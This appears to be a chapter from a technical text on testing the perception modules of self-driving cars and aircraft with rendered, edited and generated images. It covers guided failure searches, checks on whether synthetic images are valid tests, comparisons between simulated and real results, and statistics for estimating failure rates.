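The researchers trained SqueezeDet, a small car detector, on 5,000 images from a collection made by other researchers, who had let the game's own software drive around and taken pictures at intervals. They then replaced 250 of these images with images of overlapping cars and trained the detector again. They tested both versions on 200 ordinary images and 200 images of overlapping cars. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the actual cars that it finds. The figures are averages over eight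 training runs.

| Training images | Precision, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Precision, overlapping | Recall, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary | 72.9% | 37.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 4,750 ordinary, 250 overlapping | 73.1% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

The first row matters most to a tester. Precision was 10 points lower on the overlapping cars, even though the training set already contained many of them. Recall was higher, probably because each of these images shows exactly two cars, while the ordinary images can show many. The two test sets differ in more than overlap, so overlap may not explain the whole 10-point difference.

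After retraining, precision rose by 6 points and recall by less than 2. Fremont and colleagues call this improvement dramatic, which seems too strong. If the published ranges are standard deviations over the eight runs, the gain in precision is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. But the new training images and the test images of overlapping cars came from the same program, so the experiment does not show that the detector improved on overlapping cars in real streets.

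A second experiment used Scenic to compare conditions. A detector trained on 4,000 varied images had a precision of 85.7% in sunshine at noon and 72.8% in rain at midnight. Recall hardly changed (94.3% and 92.8%). The rainy night conditions therefore increased false alarms much more than missed cars, a difference that can't be seen in a single accuracy score. The researchers changed the time and the weather together, so the effects of darkness and rain can't be separated.

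Rendering makes it easy to produce many images of a rare event. Adee and colleagues found only a few suspicious scenes with cars on trailers in their recordings, but a renderer could produce ten thousand once someone had modelled the trailer.

### Altering real recordings

A tester can also edit a field image. The unedited parts keep their real texture, light and camera noise. The simplest edits, such as adding fog or rain, affect the whole image. Adding fog does not change the car's position, so the measured ground truth still applies, along with its measurement error. The tester only has to avoid fog so thick that it hides the lane.

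Inserting an object into an image may also change the correct answer. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) solves this by altering the image and its ground truth together. It uses Cityscapes, a collection of street images in which people have assigned every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. When the program pastes a car into an image, it also labels the same pixels "car" in the ground truth. It produces a new image with its labels in about 0.6 seconds, whereas a person needs about 90 minutes to label such an image carefully.

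To make a pasted car look as if it belongs, the program takes it from another image in the collection and places it at the same pixel position, which keeps its size right. It pairs two images only if their vanishing points (where parallel lines on the road appear to meet) lie in the same quarter of the picture. The lower left corner of the car's bounding box must be on the road, and the car's brightness must be within about 2% of the brightness of the area it will cover. The program doesn't add shadows, because the collection lacks the necessary information about the scene.

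Woodlief and colleagues made 50,000 images with an added car, 50,000 with an added person and 50,000 with a recoloured car. They ran five leading systems on all of them and counted an inconsistency whenever the percentage of pixels a system labelled correctly was at least one percentage point lower than on the original image. This happened in 1,210 of 750,000 runs (0.16%). Added cars caused 877 of the inconsistencies, added people 280 and recoloured cars 53.

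Many of the errors were in labelling what was behind the added object. In one image, the added car hid part of a truck, and the system labelled some of the visible part as a building. Its score fell by 23 points. The two systems with the highest scores on the Cityscapes benchmark also had the most inconsistencies, 477 and 211, so the benchmark would have been a poor guide to this weakness. Some of these inconsistencies are not faults in the systems, because human reviewers rejected up to three quarters of the more serious cases as unrealistic, depending on the system.

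The threshold of one percentage point is a poor pass condition for safety. A person 50 pixels tall, the smallest the program inserts, covers roughly a tenth of one percent of a Cityscapes image, so a system could miss that person completely without causing an inconsistency. The study usefully measures how easily an added object disturbs the labelling of a large part of the picture, but a tester interested in pedestrians would have to score each person separately.

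For the lane-keeping car, inserting objects is easier than removing them. A parked van beside the lane does not change the car's distance from the centre line, so the original measurement remains the ground truth. The tester can paste in the van, run the module and apply the contract as usual. Woodlief and colleagues tried to erase a car by having a network fill the gap, but the result was visibly distorted. The correct labels for the filled area are also unknown, because no camera recorded that part of the street.

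### Images from generative models

Generative models, such as the runway generator of Katz and colleagues, can produce variety that nobody programmed. That generator took the aircraft's position as an input, so the intended position was known for each image, but most generated images have no ground truth.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use a second model to supply the missing labels. Their tool, Detect, works with StyleGAN, a generator with 9,088 internal settings, each of which roughly controls one visible feature. For a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, Detect works like this:

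1. Generate a face and record the classifier's score for glasses.
2. Calculate which settings affect the score most, and keep a short list from each layer of the generator.
3. Shift each listed setting by a fixed amount in the direction that weakens the classifier's answer, and keep those that change the score by more than 40%.
4. Show a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) the original face, the altered face and a map of the differences, and ask whether the glasses have changed.
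5. If they have not, record that the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. If they have, adjust the shift until the classifier is just about to change its answer, and ask the vision-language model for a new label.

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that were both more than 99% accurate on glasses. In one, 65% of the influential settings related to glasses, and in the other only 41% did. The first also reacted to eyebrow height and clothing, while the second reacted to face width and lighting. Ordinary test images would not have revealed this difference.

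They also compared Detect with Mimicry, an earlier generator that blends whole images of different categories. They measured how quickly each tool finds images near the point where the classifier's answer changes, and how near those images are. Each tool started from 50 random images. For cars and dog breeds, they used a simpler version of Detect without the vision-language model.

| Task | Seconds per test, Detect | Seconds per test, Mimicry | Distance, Detect | Distance, Mimicry |
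|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 | 96.8 | 0.035 | 2.996 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 | 12.3 | 0.457 | 0.422 |
| Car detection | 3.2 | 51.0 | 0.644 | 0.259 |

Detect was faster on every task, but on car detection, the task most like a driver-assistance module, Mimicry came much closer to the point where the detector's output changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector was so robust that only coarse changes could affect it. Changing one feature at a time makes a failure easier to explain, but some failures may occur only when several features change at once.

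The labels limit where the method applies. In a check against human answers, most of the vision-language models agreed well with people on whether a picture showed a given feature, and less well on whether an alteration was relevant. Both questions are about what a picture shows, so tools like Detect suit modules that name objects, but they can't yet supply the measured ground truth that a distance contract requires.

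### Searching for the smallest margin

Whichever source of images the tester uses, there are too many possible settings to try them all, so a guided search uses the results so far to choose the next image. It uses the margin to measure how close each image came to a failure. The margin is the distance between the module's estimate and the point where it would break the contract, and it is positive if the module passes and negative if it fails.

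For a simple tolerance of 20 cm, the margin is 20 cm minus the size of the error. For a contract made of several comparisons, the usual rule is to calculate the margin of each comparison, take the smallest where the contract says "and", and take the largest where it says "or". An "if" has to be rewritten in these terms first. The lane-keeping contract then gives these margins for a car at 0.90 m with a heading of −0.12 and a correct heading estimate:

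- a distance estimate of −0.90 m (correct) has a margin of 0.132;
- an estimate of −0.74 m has a margin of 0.003;
- an estimate of −0.70 m has a margin of −0.037.

With this rule, the search would waste images at an offset of 1.15 m when the four numbers sum to about 0.163. The contract accepts sums on both sides of 0.163, but the margin falls to zero at exactly that value, where the formula switches from one branch to the other. The contract also rejects some estimates that the car can tolerate, including the −0.70 m above. A tester who has the steering equations can avoid both problems by computing the margin from the invariant itself. The margin is then the largest value of V that the invariant allows at the next step, minus the value that the estimate would produce.

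Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in an extended version of *Scenic*, used a margin to test a complete driving system. A simulated car had to turn right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The two had to stay more than 5 m apart, so the margin was the smallest distance between them during the run minus 5 m. The test had no vision module, since the car's software received its information directly from the simulator. All settings were drawn at random, without using the margin to guide the search. The Scenic language also allows guided searches, including one that starts with a given distribution and gradually shifts it towards settings that cause failures.

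A basic guided search for a vision module has five steps:

1. Choose the settings to vary, their ranges, and a budget of images.
2. Sample a few settings spread over the ranges, render the images, run the module and calculate the margins.
3. Keep the settings with the lowest margins so far.
4. Vary these slightly, and test the new images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with smaller variations each time, until the budget runs out. Record every failure on the way.

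In this invented example, the only setting is the sun's height, which ranges from 0 to 40 degrees, and the tolerance is 20 cm. After each round, the search keeps the two best heights and varies them, first by 3 degrees and then by 1 degree.

| Round | Sun heights tested | Errors (cm) | Margins (cm) | Kept for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4°, 12°, 20°, 28°, 36° | 9, 8, 13, 8, 6 | 11, 12, 7, 12, 14 | 20° and 4° |
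| 2 | 17°, 23°, 1°, 7° | 18, 10, 10, 8 | 2, 10, 10, 12 | 17° and 20° |
| 3 | 16°, 18°, 19°, 21° | 23, 16, 15, 12 | −3, 4, 5, 8 | 16° and 17° |

After 13 images, the search has found a failure at 16 degrees. Two more images, at 14 and 15 degrees, show how far the problem extends. If the errors there are 19 and 24 cm, the failures begin between 14 and 15 degrees and end between 16 and 17. Thirteen evenly spaced images from 0 to 40 degrees would have included 13.3 and 16.7 degrees but nothing in between, and could easily have missed the failure.

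The search succeeded because the error was already rising at 20 degrees. If the error had stayed at 8 cm until 17 degrees and then jumped, nothing in the first round would have directed the search there, and it would have concentrated on the harmless rise near 4 degrees. It is sensible to use part of the budget for random settings throughout, and to restart from different places. Even then, if a search finds no failure, a different search or a larger budget might still find one.

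### Searching for any change of prediction

Most published searches that test image classifiers have no contract, so they look for any alteration that changes the network's answer. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) describes one such tool, BayesWarp. It starts with a correctly classified image and calculates which pixels most influence the answer. It then draws boxes around the most influential areas, covering at most 60% of the image in total, and changes pixels only inside them. To keep the search manageable, it lays a coarse grid over the area (16 cells for large photographs), chooses one amount of change for each cell, and blends between cells.

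BayesWarp picks another category as a target and tries to raise the network's confidence in it. Let p be the confidence in the original category and q the confidence in the target. Duan and colleagues maximise

λq − (1 − λ)p, where λ = q / (q + p).

The BayesWarp paper describes λ as a weight that adapts during the search, but writing λ out turns the expression into (q² − p²) / (q + p), which equals q − p. BayesWarp therefore maximises the difference between the two confidences. This difference is negative while the network is more confident in the original category and zero when the two confidences are equal, so it is also a kind of margin, but one that measures the distance to a change in output.

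The search uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the results of untried alterations and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. From 32 random candidates, BayesWarp chooses the one with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty, so it tries both promising and poorly understood alterations. Once it has used up the budget for one target category, it moves on to the next, which stops it from finding the same mistake repeatedly.

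Duan and colleagues tested six networks, with 100 starting images for each dataset and 10,000 alterations per image. For ResNet50, a standard network for photographs, BayesWarp found 16% to 42% more changed answers than the best older tool in the comparison, depending on how it located the influential pixels. It changed ResNet50's answer for every starting image, but for two small networks that read handwritten digits, it changed the answer for at most 49% of the images.

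Replacing the guided search with random alterations in the same areas reduced the reported number of changed answers by 95%. This would be strong evidence for guidance, but the size of the effect needs an independent check. The published count without guidance is 5.0% of the full count for all six networks, to the last printed digit, which would be surprising if the results were measured separately.

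BayesWarp counts every changed answer as a failure. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that these are "decision-stability violations rather than semantic correctness violations". Among the 1,000 categories of photographs, a switch between two similar breeds of dog counts as much as a switch from a dog to a lorry. An alteration can also spoil the image so badly that a changed answer is reasonable. On an automatic similarity measure, 71% of BayesWarp's failures were close to the original image and 7% were far from it, but no person checked them for this comparison.

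A search for changed answers has little meaning for a module that estimates a distance, because almost any alteration changes the estimate by a millimetre or so. The tester has to decide how much change matters, and can use a contract to do so. A contract also allows the search to start from images on which the module is already wrong, whereas BayesWarp uses only correctly classified images. Bayesian optimisation could also search for contract violations if the tester replaced q − p with the negative of the contract's margin and kept the rest of the search, as long as every altered image still had a known ground truth. None of the generators described here has been tested in that way.

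### From counterexamples to weak conditions

A single failing image disproves the claim that the module always meets its contract. To repair the module, engineers also need to know which features of the image caused the failure. Fremont and colleagues showed how to identify them, using an image in which their detector mistook one car for three. Only one of the three boxes was correct, so the precision was 33.3%. The researchers wrote variants of the scene that changed some features and kept the rest, then rendered 150 images from each variant.

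| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Background | 50.5% |
| Slight changes of position, angle and colour | 62.8% |
| Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |

The detector still did badly against other backgrounds, so the background was not the main cause. It did much better with other cars. Further variants suggested that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera also mattered. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training images with images of close cars, precision on varied test images rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, though recall fell by about a point. Replacing the same number with cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failing image, which was only one example of the broader weakness, lowered precision to 78.7%.

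Repeating this work over many counterexamples shows the conditions in which the module performs poorly, such as "close cars at a shallow angle" or "sun between 14 and 17 degrees". Engineers can use these results to choose new training images, plan further field recordings or narrow the operating domain.

The map does not include a failure rate for ordinary use. In the junction test, the simulated car came too close to the other one in about 21% of the 2,000 runs on one map and 17% on another. But the other car went through a red light in every run, at a speed and distance drawn from ranges the researchers chose. Wider or narrower ranges would have given different percentages. A guided search distorts the rate further because, like a search of recordings for suspicious images, it deliberately collects failures. To calculate a failure rate from the map, the tester needs to know how often each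 condition occurs in use and reweight the rare cases accordingly.

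## Checking that synthetic images are valid tests

A search for failures collects every image on which the module fails, including faulty images. Before counting a synthetic failure against the module, the tester has to check that the scene could occur in the operating domain, that the recorded ground truth is still correct, and that the module fails for a reason that would also arise with a real camera. The first two checks establish that the image is valid. The third depends on the module as well as the image and is much harder.

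### How faulty images get into a test set

Renderers can produce scenes that no vehicle could meet. *LARD 2.0* sampled random positions in the landing cones of 260 airports and rendered runway images from them in five programs. Some positions were inside a hill or below the ground. In other images, the runway markings were missing, or the runway rose and fell every few tens of metres. Removing such cases left about 110,000 of the roughly 147,000 planned images.

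The ground truth from a renderer can also be wrong. In *LARD 2.0*, the same coordinates correspond to slightly different places in each renderer, so a recorded runway corner could be several metres from the painted one. For each renderer, the researchers therefore placed a virtual camera directly above each runway end, located the corners in the image and converted their positions back to coordinates.

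Altering an image can also make its recorded label wrong. Suppose a tool changes a handwritten 5 until a classifier reads it as a 6. If the picture now shows a 6, the classifier is right, but the tool records a failure. This mistake is harder to notice with the lane-keeping car. If a generative model repaints the road and shifts the lines by 30 cm, the picture may look realistic while the recorded distance is wrong by the same amount. The tester can catch this by comparing the lines' pixel positions before and after the change.

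A possible scene with correct ground truth can still cause a misleading failure. Suppose a simulator draws a bridge's shadow with a jagged edge, and the module classifies the edge as lane paint. A real shadow has a softer edge, which the module might classify correctly. If the failure disappears when the tester re-renders the scene with smoother shadows, the rendering probably caused it. Rendering can also hide failures, for example by leaving out the sensor noise that causes the module to make errors at night.

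### What people accept and what programs accept

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge images from five generators. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. An image can meet this definition even if the scene could not occur. They note, for example, that an altered picture of a dog can be recognisable and still look extremely unrealistic. A real camera image can also fail the definition, for example if the fog is so thick that nobody can find the lane. The study is therefore most useful as evidence of whether people can label generated images.

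Each generator altered or created images until a classifier gave the wrong answer. The researchers collected 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers from each generator, and 20 photographs from each of the four generators that could produce them. Every digit was supposed to be a 5, and every photograph was supposed to show a pizza. Two people judged each image, and the researchers left out any image the two disagreed on.

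| Generator | Handwritten: shows a digit | Handwritten: still a 5 | House number: shows a digit | House number: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (patches, brightness) | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz (slight pixel noise) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad (generative model) | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations (generative model) | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus (redrawn outlines) | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

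The "still a 5" columns count only images that people accepted as digits. For house numbers, the average across generators was 38%. Sinvad's images looked convincing, but most showed a different digit. A tester who trusted the tool would have reported 100 failures on house numbers. The two assessors agreed on 74 of those images and accepted 67 of them as digits, but only about six were still a 5 and therefore confirmed as failures.

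Even these figures may be optimistic, because the assessors disagreed on about a quarter of the house-number images, and the images left out were probably the hardest to read. Photographs kept their labels much more often (at least 83% of the accepted images), but there were only 20 per generator.

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns from the classifier's training images and usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the validator rejects any image whose rebuilding error exceeds a limit. SelfOracle sets this limit so that it would reject only 0.01% of ordinary images. DAIV uses the limit that best separates the training images from a second, unrelated collection.

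The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But people also accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way.

The validators did worse on the invalid images, the 95 that people rejected. SelfOracle rejected 29 of these, all DeepJanus house numbers, but it also rejected all 46 DeepJanus house numbers that people accepted. DAIV rejected 40, including 30 from DeepJanus, but it rejected every DeepJanus image. Both validators accepted every photograph, even incoherent patchworks that people did not recognise as real objects.

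These validators measure how familiar an image is, so they are poorly suited to tests of rare events. They may reject a car on a trailer, which is unusual but possible, and may accept a 5 that has been changed into a perfect 1 but is still labelled 5. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, present a newer validator designed to match human judgement, and they write that generators still often produce invalid images. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning, in which a program chooses the images that people should label, to balance accuracy against manual effort. With either approach, testers still need to check the ground truth separately.

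### Making generated images more typical

Another approach is to make the generator produce fewer bad images in the first place. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study this for StyleGAN, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Unusual codes tend to produce strange pictures, so the researchers move each code towards the average of all codes:

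new code = average + ψ × (old code − average)

Truncation is a latent regularization method that scales the code's distance from the average by ψ. At ψ = 1 the code does not change, while at ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of that distance and the picture becomes more typical.

For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images that changed a classifier's answer, and two people judged whether each was a valid example of its intended category. For handwritten digits, the number accepted rose from 11 without truncation to 20 at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 17 at ψ = 0.5. For small colour photographs, it rose from 13 to 17. For pictures of clothing, people accepted 23 without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

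The improvement on digits is plausible but uncertain. By a standard significance test, a difference as large as 11 against 20 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, 0.6 was the best of five truncation settings, which makes a lucky result more likely. The assessors did not know which setting had produced each image, but they knew its intended category, which may have made them more willing to accept it. They settled disagreements by discussion, and Merabishvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a small panel introduces subjectivity.

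Truncation also hinders the search for rare events because it removes unusual features. At ψ = 0.6, the average visual difference between the accepted digits was 22% smaller than without truncation. An adaptive version avoids much of this loss by reducing ψ for each image only until the image passes automatic checks. People accepted 15 of its 25 digits, and these varied more than the accepted digits from any fixed setting. It also needed 161 starting codes, compared with 455 at ψ = 0.6. On the colour photographs, however, the adaptive version was no better than using no truncation. For a driving module, a tester would have to check that truncation does not remove the fog or damaged paint that the test is meant to include.

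### An automatic judge for changed answers

BayesWarp, the search tool described earlier, counts every changed answer as a failure. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) presents a tool for testing vision-language models that instead checks whether the correct answer has changed too. The tool alters the picture, the question or both, and uses another vision-language model as a judge.

The judge receives the original picture and question with the known answer, and the altered version. Without access to the tested model's output, it chooses one of four verdicts: the correct answer is preserved, the correct answer has changed, the input is invalid, or the judge abstains. In a separate call, the judge then receives the output and decides whether it is correct. This order prevents a plausible wrong output from influencing the first verdict. VLTest reports a failure only if the judge finds that the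 correct answer is preserved and the output is wrong.

The tool's default configuration produced 148,314 apparent failures across six models, and the judge confirmed 81.7% of them. The correct answer had changed in 14.8% of cases, the input was invalid or the judge abstained in 2.1%, and the output was correct but worded differently in 1.4%. When the tool altered only the picture, the judge confirmed between 86% and 92% of apparent failures, depending on the model, so roughly one in ten was not confirmed even though filters had already removed doubtful images.

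Duan and colleagues also compared the judge with nine graduate students. Two students labelled each sampled input, and a third settled disagreements. The students agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures that the default configuration reported, depending on the task and type of failure. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for one of these figures runs from about 75% to 97%. The students also agreed with 85% to 95% of the sampled rejections, so the judge discarded some real failures.

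The judge may lean towards "preserved" because it is given the original answer, and the students found changes that it had missed. Like the labels for Detect's generated images, the judge's verdicts cover visible facts, not measured distances. Someone testing lane keeping could still use such a judge to check whether the lane is visible or whether a pasted van floats above the road.

Two other findings apply to image editing generally. VLTest's image generator first encodes a picture and then rebuilds it, and this alone changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of the starting pictures. Duan and colleagues compare each altered picture with the rebuilt original so that they don't mistake damage from rebuilding for an effect of the alteration. They also found that, in 8.3% of the apparent failures with both picture and question altered, the two changes together changed the correct answer although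 neither did so alone. A tester who adds fog and then a van therefore has to check the final image, even if each change was safe separately.

### Whether simulated results match real ones

These checks on images and labels cannot establish that a module behaves the same way on real and synthetic images. In 2024, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared behaviour on the two directly in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They ran small and large versions of YOLOv8, a vehicle detector from 2023, on real road scenes and simulated versions of them.

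They labelled 60 real frames of a road junction in Eindhoven for each of four conditions. They rebuilt the junction in a game engine and rendered 1,000 frames per condition, with vehicles placed at random along the lanes. The table shows the large detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of its boxes that match a labelled vehicle.

| Condition | Real frames | Simulated frames |
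|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The simulated and real scores for rain at night are almost equal, but they drop for different reasons. In the simulated frames, darkness alone caused the drop, and rain made no further difference. In the real frames, darkness had little effect unless it was also raining. An engineer who relied on the simulation would have collected more dry night images for training, when the module's weakness was wet roads at night. There was only one real video per condition, so some of the difference could also be due to the traffic on a particular evening.

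The second comparison used five scenes from KITTI and their frame-by-frame computer copies in Virtual KITTI 2, which other researchers had made. In one scene, the large detector's average score was 0.50 on both versions, even though it produced about twice as many false alarms on the real frames (1,099) as on the copies (524).

Part of this difference came from the labels rather than the detector. KITTI's human annotators left out many partly hidden cars, so correct detections of those cars were counted as false alarms. The simulator labelled every car automatically, including some that a person could hardly see, so the detector appeared to miss more vehicles. In another scene, the real frame showed at least five cars, but its synthetic copy contained only three. Before attributing a difference to the renderer, a tester should apply the same labelling rule to both images and check that both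 contain the same objects.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to validate a simulation without labelled real images. They compared how the detector's confidence changed with distance in real and simulated frames. The patterns often looked similar, but most statistical comparisons showed differences, and it was unclear which of these mattered for performance. They concluded that nobody has yet found a method that works without real data. They still consider simulation useful for stress tests and for finding difficult conditions that engineers can then photograph.

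### Comparing one simulator with another

Comparing several renderers is a preliminary check that takes less work. *LARD 2.0* uses images from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator), all generated from the same list of aircraft positions. It reserves half the airports for testing and trains eleven runway detectors: one on all five sources, five on a single source each, and five on all sources but one.

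The detector trained on all five sources performed best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on everything else, so it had apparently learned features of that simulator's runways. Leaving out one source generally reduced performance only a little. The exception was the detector trained without Google Earth images, which did slightly better on Flight Simulator images than the one trained on all five sources.

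A tester can use the same idea to examine an individual failure, by rendering the same position in every available simulator. If the module fails in only one, the cause is likely a rendering fault. Failure in all five is stronger evidence of a weakness in the module, but not proof, because the simulators may share a defect such as unrealistically clean tarmac. The *LARD 2.0* experiments compare simulators only with one another and report no results on real images.

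The collection also records whether each runway is inside the operating domain or just outside it. "Just outside" means that at least one position or angle exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. This label is useful because small differences between programs can move a borderline position across the edge. It also strongly affects the measured performance. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain scored 0.967 on them, while one trained on both groups scored 0.870, largely because correct detections of runways just outside the domain count as false alarms. When both groups counted as correct targets, the detectors scored 0.908 and 0.967 respectively.

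To make comparisons fairer, *LARD 2.0* introduces a score that selects, after the test, the near-boundary runways that give each detector its best result. The two detectors then score almost the same, 0.965 and 0.969, even though training on both groups raised the share of near-boundary runways found from 57% to 95%. For a safety test, the tester should decide before the test whether a miss just outside the domain counts, and should report results for near-boundary images separately.

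### Comparing failures pair by pair

The most direct check of a simulator is to copy real scenes and compare the module's result on each real image with its result on the copy:

1. Choose field images with measured ground truth from every important condition. Use images that had no part in training the module or adjusting the simulator.
2. Render a copy of each scene with the same camera position, lens, objects, sunlight and weather.
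3. Check that known points, such as lane edges or runway corners, appear at the same pixels in both images. In the TNO study, the virtual camera seemed to point slightly higher than the real one.
4. Run the module on both images and apply the same contract.
5. Count the pairs in which both images fail, only the real image fails, only the copy fails, or neither fails.
6. Inspect the pairs that disagree, and look for label errors, missing objects and rendering faults.

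In this invented example, a tester has made 1,000 pairs:

| | Copy fails | Copy passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Real image passes | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The module passes 95% of the real images and 95% of the copies, but the failures are mostly on different scenes. 40 of the 50 real failures do not appear in the copies, so the simulator misses 80% of them. Likewise, 40 of the 50 failures on copies are false alarms, because the module passes the matching real image. These errors cancel exactly, so the averages alone would make the simulator look excellent, and a statistical test would find no difference between them.

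The simulator still does better than chance. If failures on real images and their copies were unrelated, about 2.5 pairs would fail on both sides, but 10 do. Separating the results by condition may show where the simulator is useful. Suppose low sun accounts for 9 of the shared failures, 3 of the missed failures and 3 of the false alarms, and rain accounts for the rest. The simulator then reproduces 9 of 12 real failures in low sun but only 1 of 38 in rain. The tester could reasonably use it to search for problems with low sun, but should rely on field images for rain.

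Even when the module fails on both images in a pair, the causes may differ. If the module places the car 40 cm too far right in the real image and 35 cm too far left in the copy, the shared failure is probably a coincidence. If the errors are similar, the tester can change the suspected cause in the copy, for example by removing a shadow, and see whether the error disappears. Repeating the change on a real road, perhaps by photographing the same place when the shadow has moved, would give stronger evidence.

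If the tester copies only real images on which the module failed, the pairs show how many failures the simulator misses but not how many false alarms it raises. A random sample of real images measures both, but if the module fails on one image in a thousand, 1,000 pairs will contain about one real failure. As with searches of recordings, the tester should keep the random sample separate from the known failures, including when combining synthetic and field results in one estimate.

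Matched copies are hardest to make for rare events, where synthetic images are most needed, because there may be no field image to copy. Sometimes the tester can instead recreate a synthetic failure with a real camera, for instance by parking a loaded car trailer on a closed track. For events that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, the simulator's track record in similar conditions is the best available guide, and a synthetic failure remains a reason to investigate until someone can confirm it on a real image.

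## Calculating what the test results support

Once the tester has a verdict for each valid image, the next step is to estimate how often the module will violate its contract in use. Astorga and colleagues write that extensive monitoring against a contract gives greater confidence in the system's safety, but they do not quantify that confidence. The formulas for quantifying it are short and mostly old, but they depend on assumptions about how the tester chose the images. Several of those assumptions do not hold for images from a moving camera.

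### When no test fails

Suppose the module violates its contract on a share p of the images in use, and the tester draws n images from that use independently. The chance that all of them pass is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 1,000, a set of 100 images will pass without a failure about 90% of the time, so a clean result on 100 images is weak evidence. The chance drops to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995,

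where ln is the natural logarithm. A tester who sees 2,995 passes and no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of tests is roughly 3/p, so a claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The same formula also works in reverse. Thirty clean runs, as in the simulated landings by Li and colleagues, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

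"95% confidence" means that a module with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular module has a 95% probability of being good, which would also depend on how many bad modules reach the test.

The rule can reject good modules. A module that fails on only 1 image in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests. A tester can plan for this by allowing one failure in about 4,740 tests or two in about 6,300, which supports the same claim. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending the test after each failure until the module passes would accept bad modules more than 5% of the time. If engineers repair the module after a failure, the count restarts from zero. If measurement error leaves a case undecided, it has to count as a failure in this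 calculation.

### When failures are expected

Li and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance, so they expected thousands of violations and needed a different formula. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share can exceed the true one by luck. For n independent tests, the chance that the measured conformance is too high by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for n gives

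n = −ln δ / (2ε²).

For the landing study, Li and colleagues chose ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. Dividing −ln δ (6.908) by 2ε² (0.0002) gives 34,539 samples. They rounded up to 40,000, which reduces ε to 0.93 percentage points. If the assumptions hold, the measured conformance of 92.4% supports a true conformance of at least about 91.5%, with 99.9% confidence. For the drone, they accepted ε = 2% and δ = 1%, which requires only about 5,760 samples. For a given δ, halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed.

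Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true conformance is, so its bound is loose when failures are rare. After 2,995 tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, while the zero-failure rule gives 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million tests without a failure. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound and also works when there are some failures, so it is usually the better choice for a safety claim.

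A conformance figure applies only to the distribution it was measured on. Li and colleagues attribute the landing module's higher conformance along simulated landings (98.6%) to the sampling. For the drone, conformance was 72.4% on the samples used for the contract and 93.6% along simulated flights. A supplier could quote either number for the same module and contract, so a percentage means little unless the supplier also describes how the images were sampled.

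### Frames from the same run

All these formulas assume independent tests, but consecutive frames show nearly the same road in the same light. The 800 simulated lane runs described earlier had 400 frames each, or 320,000 in total. Suppose the verdicts on any two frames from the same run have a correlation of r. The variance of the measured pass rate is then larger than for independent frames by a factor of

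1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of frames per run. With r = 0.1, which is an assumed value, the factor is 40.9, and the 320,000 frames carry as much information about the pass rate as 7,824 independent ones.

| Runs | Frames per run | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 320,000 | 7,824 |
| 800 | 4,000 | 3,200,000 | 7,982 |
| 8,000 | 40 | 320,000 | 65,306 |

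Making every run ten times longer adds almost no information, but spreading the same number of frames over ten times as many runs increases it more than eightfold. For field images, this means making many short recordings on different days and roads.

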